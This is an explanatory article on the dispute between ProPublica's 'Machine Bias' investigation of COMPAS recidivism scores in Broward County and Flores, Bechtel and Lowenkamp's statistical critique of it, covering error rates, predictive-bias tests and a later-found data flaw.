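# Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's Critique of ProPublica's "Machine Bias" Analysis

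## The COMPAS score, the ProPublica investigation and its critics

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment that US courts, jails and probation offices use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now equivant, developed it. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the scores of defendants in one Florida county. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Four months later Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed the same data and found no predictive bias by race. They also accused the journalists of faulty statistics and of straying from their own code of ethics.

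*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a re-examination of the records, lists the investigation among the events that propelled research into algorithmic fairness. ProPublica and its critics worked from the same scores and the same arrests, so they disagree mostly about which numbers count as evidence of bias.

### The score and its use in Broward County

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Their COMPAS software dates from 1998. It uses 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others filled in from criminal records. None asks about race, but some ask whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many friends take drugs illegally, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the exact calculations secret. Brennan said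 it is hard to build such a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out lowers accuracy.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) compares the software's method to how insurers price car accidents. The software turns a person's answers into a raw score, then ranks that score from 1 to 10 against a norm group, a reference population of people from prison, jail or probation. Each agency chooses its own norm group. In the guide's example, someone who scores 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the norm group and more risky than 30 percent. A score of 4 therefore does not mean a 40 percent chance of rearrest. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

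COMPAS has separate scales for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. The guide suggests that a pretrial office might use only the failure-to-appear scales and leave the others to probation officers. Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, scored its pretrial defendants on all three.

The county adopted risk scores to reduce overcrowding in its jails, which a court-appointed monitor had overseen since 1994. In 2008 the sheriff's office decided to use the scores instead of building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people charged with murder and other capital crimes, and gave the results to the judges who decided on pretrial release. The county did not use the scores at sentencing. It is unclear how much they influenced judges' decisions. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the release hearings, told ProPublica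 that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. Angwin and colleagues found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer jail stays before trial, and noted that poverty could explain it, since poorer defendants struggle to post bond. A wrong score in this data therefore does not necessarily mean that someone was wrongly kept in jail.

### ProPublica's data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the journalists' methods. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial, they discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

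To find out what those people had done afterwards, the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched the records to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches, and the journalists found an error rate of 3.75 percent in a random sample of 400 cases.

ProPublica defined a rearrest as a jail booking for a new crime committed after the one that led to the score. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within that time. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending because police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest the wrong person. Flores and colleagues also used rearrest and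 listed it among the limitations of their work.

ProPublica limited its main table to the 7,214 people with a full two years of records. It combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group and treated any score in that group as a prediction of rearrest.

### Four rates from one table

ProPublica's table groups defendants by score band and by whether they were later rearrested. Of the 7,214 defendants, 3,696 are Black, 2,454 are white, and the rest are of other races. The base rates below are calculated from the table's counts.

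| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no rearrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no rearrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, rearrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The base rate is the share of defendants in a group who were rearrested, whatever their scores. It was 1,901 out of 3,696 for Black defendants and 966 out of 2,454 for white defendants.

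The false positive rate is the share of people with no rearrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Among those not rearrested, it had given that rating to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). *Machine Bias* opens with an example, the case of an 18-year-old Black woman who, with a friend, took a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS rated her high risk, but two years later she had no new charges.

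The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low risk. It was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. The story pairs the young woman with a 41-year-old white man who was caught shoplifting tools and already had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated him low risk. He later broke into a warehouse and was serving an eight-year sentence when the story appeared.

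Positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who were rearrested. It was 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854). By this measure, a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, though it was correct slightly more often for Black defendants.

The two sides of the dispute could reach opposite conclusions from the same defendants without either making an arithmetic error. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants as higher risk who were not rearrested. They are 45 percent of all Black defendants who were not rearrested, but only 37 percent of Black defendants rated higher risk. The 349 white defendants in the same position are 23 percent of white defendants who were not rearrested and 41 percent of white defendants rated higher risk.

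ProPublica emphasized the error rates. In its headline, it described software used across the country to predict future criminals and added, "And it's biased against blacks." Its journalists also interpreted regressions that adjusted for criminal history, age and gender as evidence of bias against black people. Northpointe had disputed the analysis in a letter before the story ran.

The journalists reported the near-equal predictive values in their methods paper, which gives the 63 and 59 percent figures and notes that higher-scoring Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white ones. In a printout from May 24, 2016, the day after publication, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) introduce the two figures as the rates at which the algorithm "made mistakes", when they are the rates at which its higher-risk ratings proved right. They also misstate the low band as 1 to 3 and the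 medium band as 4 to 7. ProPublica later corrected both passages, and the tables are identical in the two versions. The news story, which far more people read, has a table with only the two error rates by race.

In "Machine Bias," Angwin and colleagues wrote that COMPAS was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61 percent of the people it flagged were rearrested. That figure is the positive predictive value for everyone in the table. If people had been flagged by coin flip, about 45 percent of those flagged would have been rearrested, which is the overall base rate, not 50 percent.

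### The critics and their stake

Anthony Flores taught at California State University, Bakersfield. Kristin Bechtel worked at the Crime and Justice Institute, part of a nonprofit called Community Resources for Justice (CRJ). Christopher Lowenkamp worked in the probation and pretrial office of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

Lowenkamp had already studied race and risk scores with Jennifer Skeem of the University of California, Berkeley. They examined about 34,000 federal offenders to test the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise someone. They found that Black offenders had higher average scores and concluded that bias did not explain the difference. ProPublica described this study in both its story and its methods paper but did not adopt its approach. The contents of the U.S. Courts' *Evidence-based Practices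 in Action* (2011), a special issue of *Federal Probation*, also list Lowenkamp as a co-author of the article on how the federal tool was built and validated.

His employer, the Administrative Office, is also listed as the publisher of *Federal Probation* in the journal's June 2016 issue. That issue lists Nancy Beatty Gregoire as executive editor and includes a notice that articles express their authors' views and not the agency's. According to the contents list from the U.S. Courts, the September issue that printed the critique also contained an article by Gregoire, Lowenkamp and two others, and at least three more that Lowenkamp co-wrote. ProPublica disclosed that one of its own funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a different risk tool. These ties don't show who read the data correctly, but the critique did come from inside the profession that builds and uses such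 scores.

American prisons held 1,561,500 people at the end of 2014, and 37 percent of them were Black, compared with 13 percent of the population. Flores and colleagues saw rare bipartisan support for reducing those numbers, and they thought risk scores could help by identifying people whom officials could safely supervise outside prison. A sentencing bill then before Congress would have required such assessments in federal prisons. They said they wrote the critique because they feared that worries about racial bias would stall reform, and that Black and Hispanic people would lose the most if that happened. As evidence that the damage had begun, they cited a later ProPublica article in which David Patton, who chaired the federal defenders' legislative committee, doubted whether anyone could develop a suitable tool for prisoners, or one free of the racial biases of current tools. Patton's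 remark shows that the story had entered the policy debate, but not that it slowed any reform.

They also argued that risk scores should be compared with the justice system as it stands. If police, prosecutors and judges are already biased, an imperfect score based on objective data might still reduce the total bias. That is a reason to want good risk tools, but it doesn't help determine whether COMPAS is one.

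Flores and colleagues did not endorse the use of risk assessment at sentencing, though they supported it at certain other points in the correctional system. They were not advocating for COMPAS, and they made no blanket claim about race and all risk tools. In their less guarded conclusion, they hoped to give "some comfort" to policymakers about the fairness of risk assessments in general, and wrote that such tools hold considerable promise for reform. CRJ went further in its summary of the paper, writing that 30 years of research had shown risk assessment could be done without racial bias.

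### From the July draft to the September article

The critique circulated before the journal printed it. A draft with July 11 in its file name lists the authors in a different order (Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel) and has most of the published argument: the same five objections, the same regressions and nearly the same concluding section. By September the authors had added the comparison with the existing justice system and two tables of false positives and false negatives. In the draft, they had criticized ProPublica's error-rate analysis without recalculating the rates.

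In the draft, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote that "we aren't inferring that they had an agenda" before remarking that journalists are better equipped to report research news than to make it. The published article keeps the remark but drops the disclaimer, which changes the tone. The cut may have been ordinary editing, and the article does not accuse ProPublica of an agenda. But both versions also refer to "data torturing", the practice of searching data for a significant result to make one's point, and the published version has no disclaimer to soften that charge.

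Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote in their limitations that numerous colleagues had read the article but "it was not a blind review", and that the research had yet to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. That sentence also survived unchanged. The colleagues they thanked were well qualified, and most were close to the subject. Skeem and John Monahan had written with Lowenkamp on risk assessment, Ralph Serin had co-written two articles with him in the same September issue, and Edward Latessa had developed a risk tool used in Ohio.

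The admission is candid but slightly awkward, because the same three researchers, with Alexander Holsinger, had warned in the June issue of *Federal Probation* against building policy on well-marketed studies that had not gone through blind peer review and replication. Their critique had not gone through blind review either. Its tests can still be checked, because ProPublica had posted its data and code, and the critics used both.

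## The reanalysis that found no predictive bias by race

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested COMPAS for racial bias using the method psychologists have used since the late 1960s to check exams and hiring tests for bias. COMPAS passed when predicting any rearrest, but the result for violent rearrest is less clear-cut than their article suggests.

### The test for predictive bias

The method dates to Cleary's 1968 study of three colleges. It tests whether people with the same score later do equally well, regardless of group. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, give the example of a Black and a white applicant with identical SAT scores. If the test has no predictive bias, both have the same predicted college grades.

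The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adopt this idea. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association have published them jointly since 1966. NCME calls them the gold standard for guidance on testing on its *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition uses the term "predictive bias" when test scores relate to an outcome differently in one group than in another.

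To run the test, a researcher fits a line that predicts the outcome from the score, then checks whether each group needs its own line. Two lines can differ in height (the intercept) or in steepness (the slope). If only the intercepts differ, one group has more of the outcome at every score. If the slopes differ, the score separates people more sharply in one group than in the other. For a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest, the line predicts the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of rearrest divided by the chance of no rearrest:

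log odds of rearrest = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × Black + b3 × (score × Black)

"Black" is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. The intercepts differ if b2 is not zero, and the slopes differ if b3 is not zero. Researchers usually convert these coefficients to odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

The critics' main argument is that a gap in average scores does not count as bias on this test. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, compare it to weighing people. Women weigh less than men on average, but that doesn't make the scale biased. Black defendants in Broward County had higher COMPAS scores than white defendants, and they were also rearrested more often. If COMPAS had given both groups the same average score despite that difference, the same score would have meant a different chance of rearrest for each group.

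The *Standards* were written for educational and psychological tests. Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that they also suit risk scores, because such scores exist to predict and so, most importantly, should predict equally well for everyone. They also point out that, under the *Standards*, even when a tool has no predictive bias, its users should also examine gaps in average scores and, if two tools are equally valid and cost about the same, choose the one with the smaller gap. Flores and colleagues did not compare COMPAS with another tool.

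### The federal study

Skeem and Lowenkamp had already applied the test to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a federal tool with 15 items and a maximum score of 18. Their manuscript was under review when the critics cited it, and the final version, *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), appeared in *Criminology*.

Skeem and Lowenkamp began with 48,475 Black and white offenders whom probation officers had scored at least a year earlier. The Black offenders were younger and more often male, which by itself raises the chance of rearrest. To separate race from these differences, they paired each Black offender with a white offender of the same age, sex and type of offense. This left 33,074 people, though the abstract gives 34,794. Because tiny differences can reach statistical significance in a group this large, they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.001, meaning that chance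 alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

When the outcome was any arrest, neither the slope nor the intercept differed significantly by race at the paper's stricter threshold, though both came fairly close. The test statistics imply p-values of about 0.001 for the slope and 0.003 for the intercept, so both would have been significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05. But the differences were very small, and adding race to the score barely improved the predictions.

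For violent arrest, the slopes matched but the intercepts differed. At the same score, white offenders' odds of a violent arrest were 0.83 times those of Black offenders. Among people rated moderate risk, 14 percent of white offenders and 16 percent of Black offenders had a violent arrest. Skeem and Lowenkamp described this as a modest overestimation of white offenders' risk and concluded that there was "little evidence of test bias". They had named violent arrest as their most trustworthy outcome because police have less discretion over it than over other arrests, such as those for drugs.

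### Equal accuracy within each group

Flores and colleagues started from ProPublica's files and code and kept only Black and white defendants. Their sample for any rearrest had 5,278 people (3,175 Black and 2,103 white), and their sample for violent rearrest had 3,967. They used the full COMPAS score, from 1 to 10, instead of the three risk bands, and reported that the bands gave the same results.

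Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp first compared how accurate the scores were for each race, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. By a common rule of thumb, an AUC of 0.64 is a medium effect and 0.71 is a large one.

| | White, any rearrest | Black, any rearrest | White, violent rearrest | Black, violent rearrest |
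|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Low band, rearrested | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium band, rearrested | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High band, rearrested | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |
| Base rate | 39% | 52% | 12% | 21% |

The AUCs for Black and white defendants are nearly equal, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found no significant difference between them. COMPAS ranked Black defendants against each other about as well as it ranked white defendants against each other. If it had worked well only for white defendants, their AUC would have been clearly higher.

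Flores and colleagues were wrong to write that the equal AUCs contradict ProPublica's conclusions. If Northpointe had added two points to every Black defendant's score, the order of Black defendants would stay the same, and so would their AUC, but a Black defendant who scored 7 would be no riskier than one who scored 5 before the change. Equal AUCs cannot rule out a shift like that. They are also compatible with the unequal error rates that ProPublica reported, because those depend on where each group's scores fall relative to the cutoff.

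The rearrest rates by band address the question more directly. In the medium and high bands, the two groups differ by only two or three percentage points for any rearrest. The gap is larger in the low band, where 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants were rearrested. Based on a calculation from the article's counts, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But it doesn't necessarily mean that equal scores carried unequal risks, because the low band covers scores from 1 to 4, and Black defendants may have had more of the 3s and 4s.

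In every band and for both outcomes, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants. If COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk compared with white defendants', the white defendants in each band should have been rearrested more often.

### What race adds once the score is known

The regressions can detect the kind of shift that the AUCs miss. For each outcome, Flores and colleagues fitted four models, all of which included age and gender. One added race, another the score, a third both, and a fourth both plus their interaction, which tests whether the score's slope differs by race.

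| | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for Black defendants, without the score | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Odds ratio for Black defendants, with the score | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Odds ratio for each extra point of score, with race included | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Odds ratio for the interaction | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Log-likelihood, score without race | -3247.00 | -1644.70 |
| Log-likelihood, score and race | -3246.14 | -1642.12 |
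| Log-likelihood, score, race and interaction | -3246.11 | -1642.11 |

Without the COMPAS score in the model, Black defendants have 45 percent higher odds of any rearrest than white defendants of the same age and gender. Adding the score reduces the difference to 9 percent. Each additional point is associated with 30 percent higher odds of rearrest, and the race-by-score interaction (an odds ratio of 0.99) shows that this increase is almost the same for both groups.

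The log-likelihoods measure how well each model fits the data, and values closer to zero are better. A standard test, the likelihood-ratio test, uses twice the improvement from one model to the next to check whether the added variable helps. When the outcome is any rearrest, neither adding race to the score (p of about 0.19) nor then adding the interaction (about 0.8) detectably improves the fit. These p-values are calculated from the published table, since the article reports only whether the results were significant.

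This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the bias claim, that COMPAS inflated Black defendants' scores, at least when the scores are measured against rearrest. If COMPAS had added two unearned points to every Black defendant's score, the same model would have shown an odds ratio of about 0.64 for race, because Black defendants would have been rearrested much less often than white defendants with equal scores. The actual estimate was 1.09, meaning slightly higher odds of rearrest for Black defendants than for white defendants with equal scores.

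The slope result deserves a little more caution. Flores and colleagues cite Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce's *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* as a source for the method, but that paper is largely a warning about it. Aguinis and colleagues found in simulations that the test often misses real slope differences, even in big samples. They recalculated an earlier employment study of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers and estimated that it had only a 10 percent chance of detecting the kind of slope difference at issue. The two groups in the COMPAS data are much closer in size, which makes a difference easier to detect, and an estimate of 0.99 does not suggest a hidden one. Still, Flores and colleagues did not report what size of difference their test could have detected.

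A second qualification is that the critics' models compare Black and white defendants who have the same score and are also of the same age and gender. Calibration means that Black and white defendants with the same score have the same chance of rearrest, with nothing else held constant. The models do not test this directly, though a judge who sees a 6 needs to know what chance of rearrest it represents. The choice can matter, as it did in the federal study. When Skeem and Lowenkamp dropped the matching and used all 48,475 offenders, white offenders' odds of any arrest at a given score fell from 0.92 to 0.81 times those of Black offenders, and their odds of violent arrest fell from 0.83 to 0.74 times.

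Flores and colleagues write that a COMPAS score "translates into roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" regardless of race. Their regressions support this for defendants of the same age and gender. For defendants in general, the evidence is the recidivism rates in each score band, which are similar across races in the upper two bands and less similar in the lowest.

### The violent-rearrest result

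Black defendants' odds of violent rearrest were 24 percent higher than those of white defendants with the same score, age and gender. The article says that race "becomes insignificant" once the score is in the model. But adding race improves the log-likelihood in its table from -1644.70 to -1642.12, which implies p of about 0.02 and is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The label may reflect a stricter significance threshold. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp mark significant results with an asterisk but never define it. Elsewhere they write that 0.001 would have suited ProPublica's sample of more than 10,000 people. A value of 0.02 would not qualify under that threshold, but their own sample for this model was only 3,967. They also advised focusing on an effect's size and confidence interval more than on whether it "reaches" significance, yet they gave no interval here. The published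 figures imply one of roughly 1.03 to 1.49, which is compatible with almost no difference or with a substantial one.

Black defendants were rearrested for violence more often than white defendants with the same score. If this difference is predictive bias, the score understated Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', the opposite of what ProPublica's headline suggests. The federal study found a difference in the same direction and of similar size.

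The intercept difference may not be a flaw in COMPAS, since Aguinis and colleagues showed that imperfect measurement can produce intercept differences where no real ones exist. In employment data, the group with higher average test scores and better job performance tends to have the higher intercept. The COMPAS data have the same pattern, since Black defendants had both higher scores and more rearrests. Even so, the *Standards* count an intercept difference in either direction as predictive bias, so "in all instances, we failed to find evidence" is too strong. Skeem and Lowenkamp's wording, "little evidence", fits the COMPAS results better.

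### An error in ProPublica's data

Both sides also used a flawed data file. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described the flaw in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, three years after the dispute began.

ProPublica's criminal records ran to April 1, 2016, so only people scored by April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The journalists applied that cutoff only to people who were not rearrested. Someone scored in October 2014 stayed in the file if police arrested them again before the records ended, and was dropped if not. As a result, the file included 998 rearrested people who should not have been there, which made the total number of rearrested people 44 percent too high. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The rate falls from 51 to 43 percent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white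 defendants.

Barenstein lists the critics' article among the works that missed the error. The article's base rates, its rearrest rates for each risk band, and the predicted probabilities in its graphs are all too high. The true share of high-risk defendants rearrested within two years is therefore lower than the roughly three-quarters shown in its table.

The 998 extra people affect their comparisons between groups less. An AUC depends on how the scores of rearrested people compare with everyone else's, and the extra people scored much like the other rearrested people. Of the extra people, 62 percent had a medium or high score, compared with 63 percent of the other rearrested people. Barenstein found that the curve used to calculate the AUC hardly changed for defendants as a whole. Odds ratios should also be fairly stable, because the extra cases raise the odds of rearrest in both groups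 by similar amounts.

The correction does change the results slightly, however. In Barenstein's counts, it raises the odds ratio for rearrest between Black and white defendants from 1.63 to 1.73, before any adjustment for score, age or gender. The critics' 1.09 might therefore rise a little too, but Barenstein did not rerun their models. In the corrected data, 27 percent of low-risk Black defendants and 22 percent of low-risk white defendants were rearrested. For those with medium or high scores, the figures were 55 and 49 percent. Black defendants were still rearrested more often in both groups, as the critics found, and the gap for medium and high scores is slightly wider than before the correction.

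The violent-rearrest figures are also flawed because the file ProPublica released for this outcome leaves out people rearrested only for nonviolent offenses, who should be counted as having no violent rearrest. The critics' models therefore compare people rearrested for violence with people who were not rearrested at all. This inflates the 17 percent base rate for violence in their article and could push the odds ratio of 1.24 up or down.

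### The limits the critics acknowledged

Flores and colleagues listed several limitations besides the lack of blind review and the reliance on rearrest. They left out defendants who were neither Black nor white, so their analysis did not fully replicate ProPublica's. They also did not know whether their findings would hold for other samples, jurisdictions or risk tools, which is in some tension with their hope of reassuring policymakers about risk assessment in general.

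Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp did not rerun ProPublica's survival models, which track how long people go before a rearrest. ProPublica had used these models to test whether COMPAS predicted differently for Black and white defendants. The critics attacked ProPublica's interpretation of the models, but used a different kind of regression to test the same question themselves.

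## The objections to ProPublica's methods and the journalists' answers

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp raised five objections to ProPublica's analysis. Julia Angwin answered in *Pro Publica comments on "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses"*, a marked-up copy of their article. ProPublica also addressed many of the same points in a technical response to Northpointe, which had published its own 37-page critique.

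### Testing a supervision tool on people awaiting trial

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica tested COMPAS on the wrong people. They wrote that Northpointe developed the general and violent reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, while tools for pretrial defendants usually predict other outcomes, such as missing a court date. ProPublica dropped the probation and parole cases and did not count arrests for failure to appear. The critics thought this mistake alone discredited the study.

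They also acknowledged that Broward County gives these scales to pretrial defendants. ProPublica had kept only those defendants because the county used the score mainly for pretrial release decisions, a reason it also gave Northpointe. That is a good reason, because a tool should be studied on the people it is used on, even if it wasn't designed for them. Rudin, Wang and Coker, three Duke University researchers, instead blamed the county. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they cited its pretrial decisions as an example of assessing people with the wrong COMPAS score.

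The objection to ProPublica's use of pretrial defendants would also discredit the critics' own finding of no bias, because their reanalysis used the same defendants.

Studying pretrial defendants does limit how far ProPublica's results apply. People rated high risk in Broward were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people rated low risk, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's validation study. The score may work less well on pretrial defendants, although the two studies also differed in their records and samples. ProPublica did not analyze the failure-to-appear score, which is the COMPAS scale meant for pretrial use.

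### Turning three risk bands into two

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had treated the three risk bands as yes-or-no predictions, which they compared to expecting an insurance agent to know exactly which drivers will crash. In their data, 55 percent of people rated medium risk were rearrested. They have a point, because many people correctly rated medium risk will not be rearrested, and it is misleading to count each of those ratings as a mistake.

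Jeff Larson of ProPublica defended the split in an August 2016 GitHub discussion with the user abegong (2016). He argued that anyone who uses a score has to choose a threshold, and that people above it face more consequences. He added that medical researchers routinely treat prognostic scores this way. ProPublica took its threshold from Northpointe's guide, which says that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. This guidance is a reasonable basis for a cutoff in probation work, but weaker evidence of how judges used the scores before trial.

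The critics also objected to where ProPublica split the three risk bands. They wrote that researchers should test both possible splits, first grouping medium with high and then medium with low, as their own recalculation did. In the table, "flagged" means placed in the riskier group.

| | White, medium or high flagged | Black, medium or high flagged | White, only high flagged | Black, only high flagged |
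|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no rearrest | 999 | 873 | 1,220 | 1,303 |
| Flagged, no rearrest | 282 | 641 | 61 | 211 |
| Not flagged, rearrest | 408 | 473 | 660 | 1,027 |
| Flagged, rearrest | 414 | 1,188 | 162 | 634 |
| False positive rate | 22% | 42% | 5% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 28% | 80% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Share of unflagged people with no rearrest | 71% | 65% | 65% | 56% |

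The first two columns differ slightly from ProPublica's figures because the critics used a smaller sample.

Flagging only high scores lowers the false positive rate for both races and raises the false negative rate. Flores and colleagues concluded that the recommended procedure produces "a somewhat different pattern of results", which they said called ProPublica's conclusions into question. But the racial disparity remains. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.9 times the white rate under ProPublica's split and 2.9 times when only high scores are flagged. The gap shrinks from 20 to 9 percentage points because fewer people of either race are flagged. Among defendants who were rearrested, white defendants are also still more likely to have gone unflagged.

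ProPublica had already tested the second split, which counts only high scores, and reported in its methods paper a false positive rate of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The critics did not mention this result, which their recalculation largely confirms.

The choice of split weakens an argument that ProPublica made later, in a plain-language reply to Northpointe. COMPAS had rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk, but only 51 percent were rearrested. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 percent. ProPublica concluded that the higher-risk group included too many Black defendants and too few white ones, but that conclusion depends on the cutoff. If only high scores count, the critics' table implies that COMPAS flagged 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants, far fewer than were rearrested in either group.

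*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the flaw in ProPublica's data file had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The extra people in the file were all rearrested, so they don't affect the false positive rate.

### Higher scores for similar defendants

Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of treating a difference in average scores as proof of bias. "This is not true—not true at all," they wrote. ProPublica did begin with charts showing that white defendants' scores clustered at the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. But the journalists cautioned in their methods paper that these charts did not account for other differences between the groups, and they ran a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants to adjust for them.

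The regression estimated the odds that a defendant would receive a medium or high score, given race, gender, age group, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person was rearrested within two years:

log odds of a medium or high score = -1.526 + 0.477 × Black + terms for the other factors

The constant, -1.526, corresponds to a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later rearrest. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the sum is -1.049, which corresponds to a 25.9 percent chance. That is 1.45 times as high, which is how ProPublica arrived at "45 percent more likely". The same calculation for violent reoffending, with a coefficient of 0.659, gave an increase of 77 percent.

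The 45 percent figure therefore applies to one kind of defendant, though ProPublica presented it as if it applied to Black defendants in general. For two men under 25 who face felony charges, have three prior offenses each and are later rearrested, the model gives the white man a 78 percent chance of a medium or high score and the Black man an 85 percent chance. The Black man is thus 9 percent more likely to get such a score. Being Black multiplies the odds by a constant 1.61, whatever the other factors.

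The critics were also puzzled that ProPublica had used later rearrest to predict an earlier score, and they suspected the journalists had confused their independent and dependent variables. Northpointe had made a similar complaint, and ProPublica replied that the model "wasn't trying to predict who would recidivate". The journalists were testing whether race was related to higher scores among otherwise similar defendants, and had added later rearrest as a further control.

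A regression can describe how scores differ among people with the same later outcome, even though the scores came first, which answers the charge of confusion. But such a difference doesn't establish bias. Two people who weren't rearrested can have had very different chances of rearrest, and the model treats them as equally risky unless its few other controls capture the difference. COMPAS also uses information missing from the model, such as answers about work and drug use. Angwin and colleagues went too far when they told readers that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

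ProPublica's evidence of bias was stronger for women than for Black defendants. In the same regression, women were 19 percent more likely than similar men to get a higher score. Rearrests supported the suspicion of bias, since 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. In the critics' own regressions, women's odds of rearrest were 0.61 times those of men of the same race, age and score, a difference the critics marked as significant but did not discuss. COMPAS therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The critics' regressions show no such overstatement of Black defendants' risk.

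ProPublica made one clear error when it defended its findings. It told Northpointe that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own table shows the opposite, with rates of 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants. The journalists had misread the likelihood ratio, which is how many times a higher-risk rating multiplies the odds of rearrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds, so their odds were still slightly lower after the increase.

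### How a crude measure of age could look like race

Rudin, Wang and Coker offered another explanation for ProPublica's race coefficient in 2020. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, they argued that ProPublica had modeled age too crudely, and that some of the effect of age may have shown up as an effect of race.

Northpointe's formula is secret, so they tried to reconstruct the part that depends on age. They plotted defendants' raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores often belonged to people with no criminal history, so age should account for most of the score. If the score fell by the same amount each year, as Northpointe's guide implies, the lowest scores would form a straight line, but the general raw score falls by about 0.056 points a year until age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

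ProPublica divided defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Its regression therefore did not distinguish a 26-year-old from a 44-year-old, although under the reconstructed formula the younger person's raw score would be about 0.8 points higher because of age alone. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within these groups, the regression could attribute part of the effect of age to race.

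Rudin and colleagues first repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly modified data and also found a large, significant race coefficient. They then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the raw scores and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions. In the linear model, the simplest of the four, the typical error for the general score fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

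This is a serious objection to ProPublica's regression, but it does not prove that age explains the race coefficient. Prediction can improve only slightly even when there is a modest average difference between groups. Rudin and colleagues wrote that it was "easily possible" for race to appear significant because of the age groups, but they did not show that this had happened. They also had none of the questionnaire answers for the scales on substance abuse or on work and education, which they expected to be highly correlated with race.

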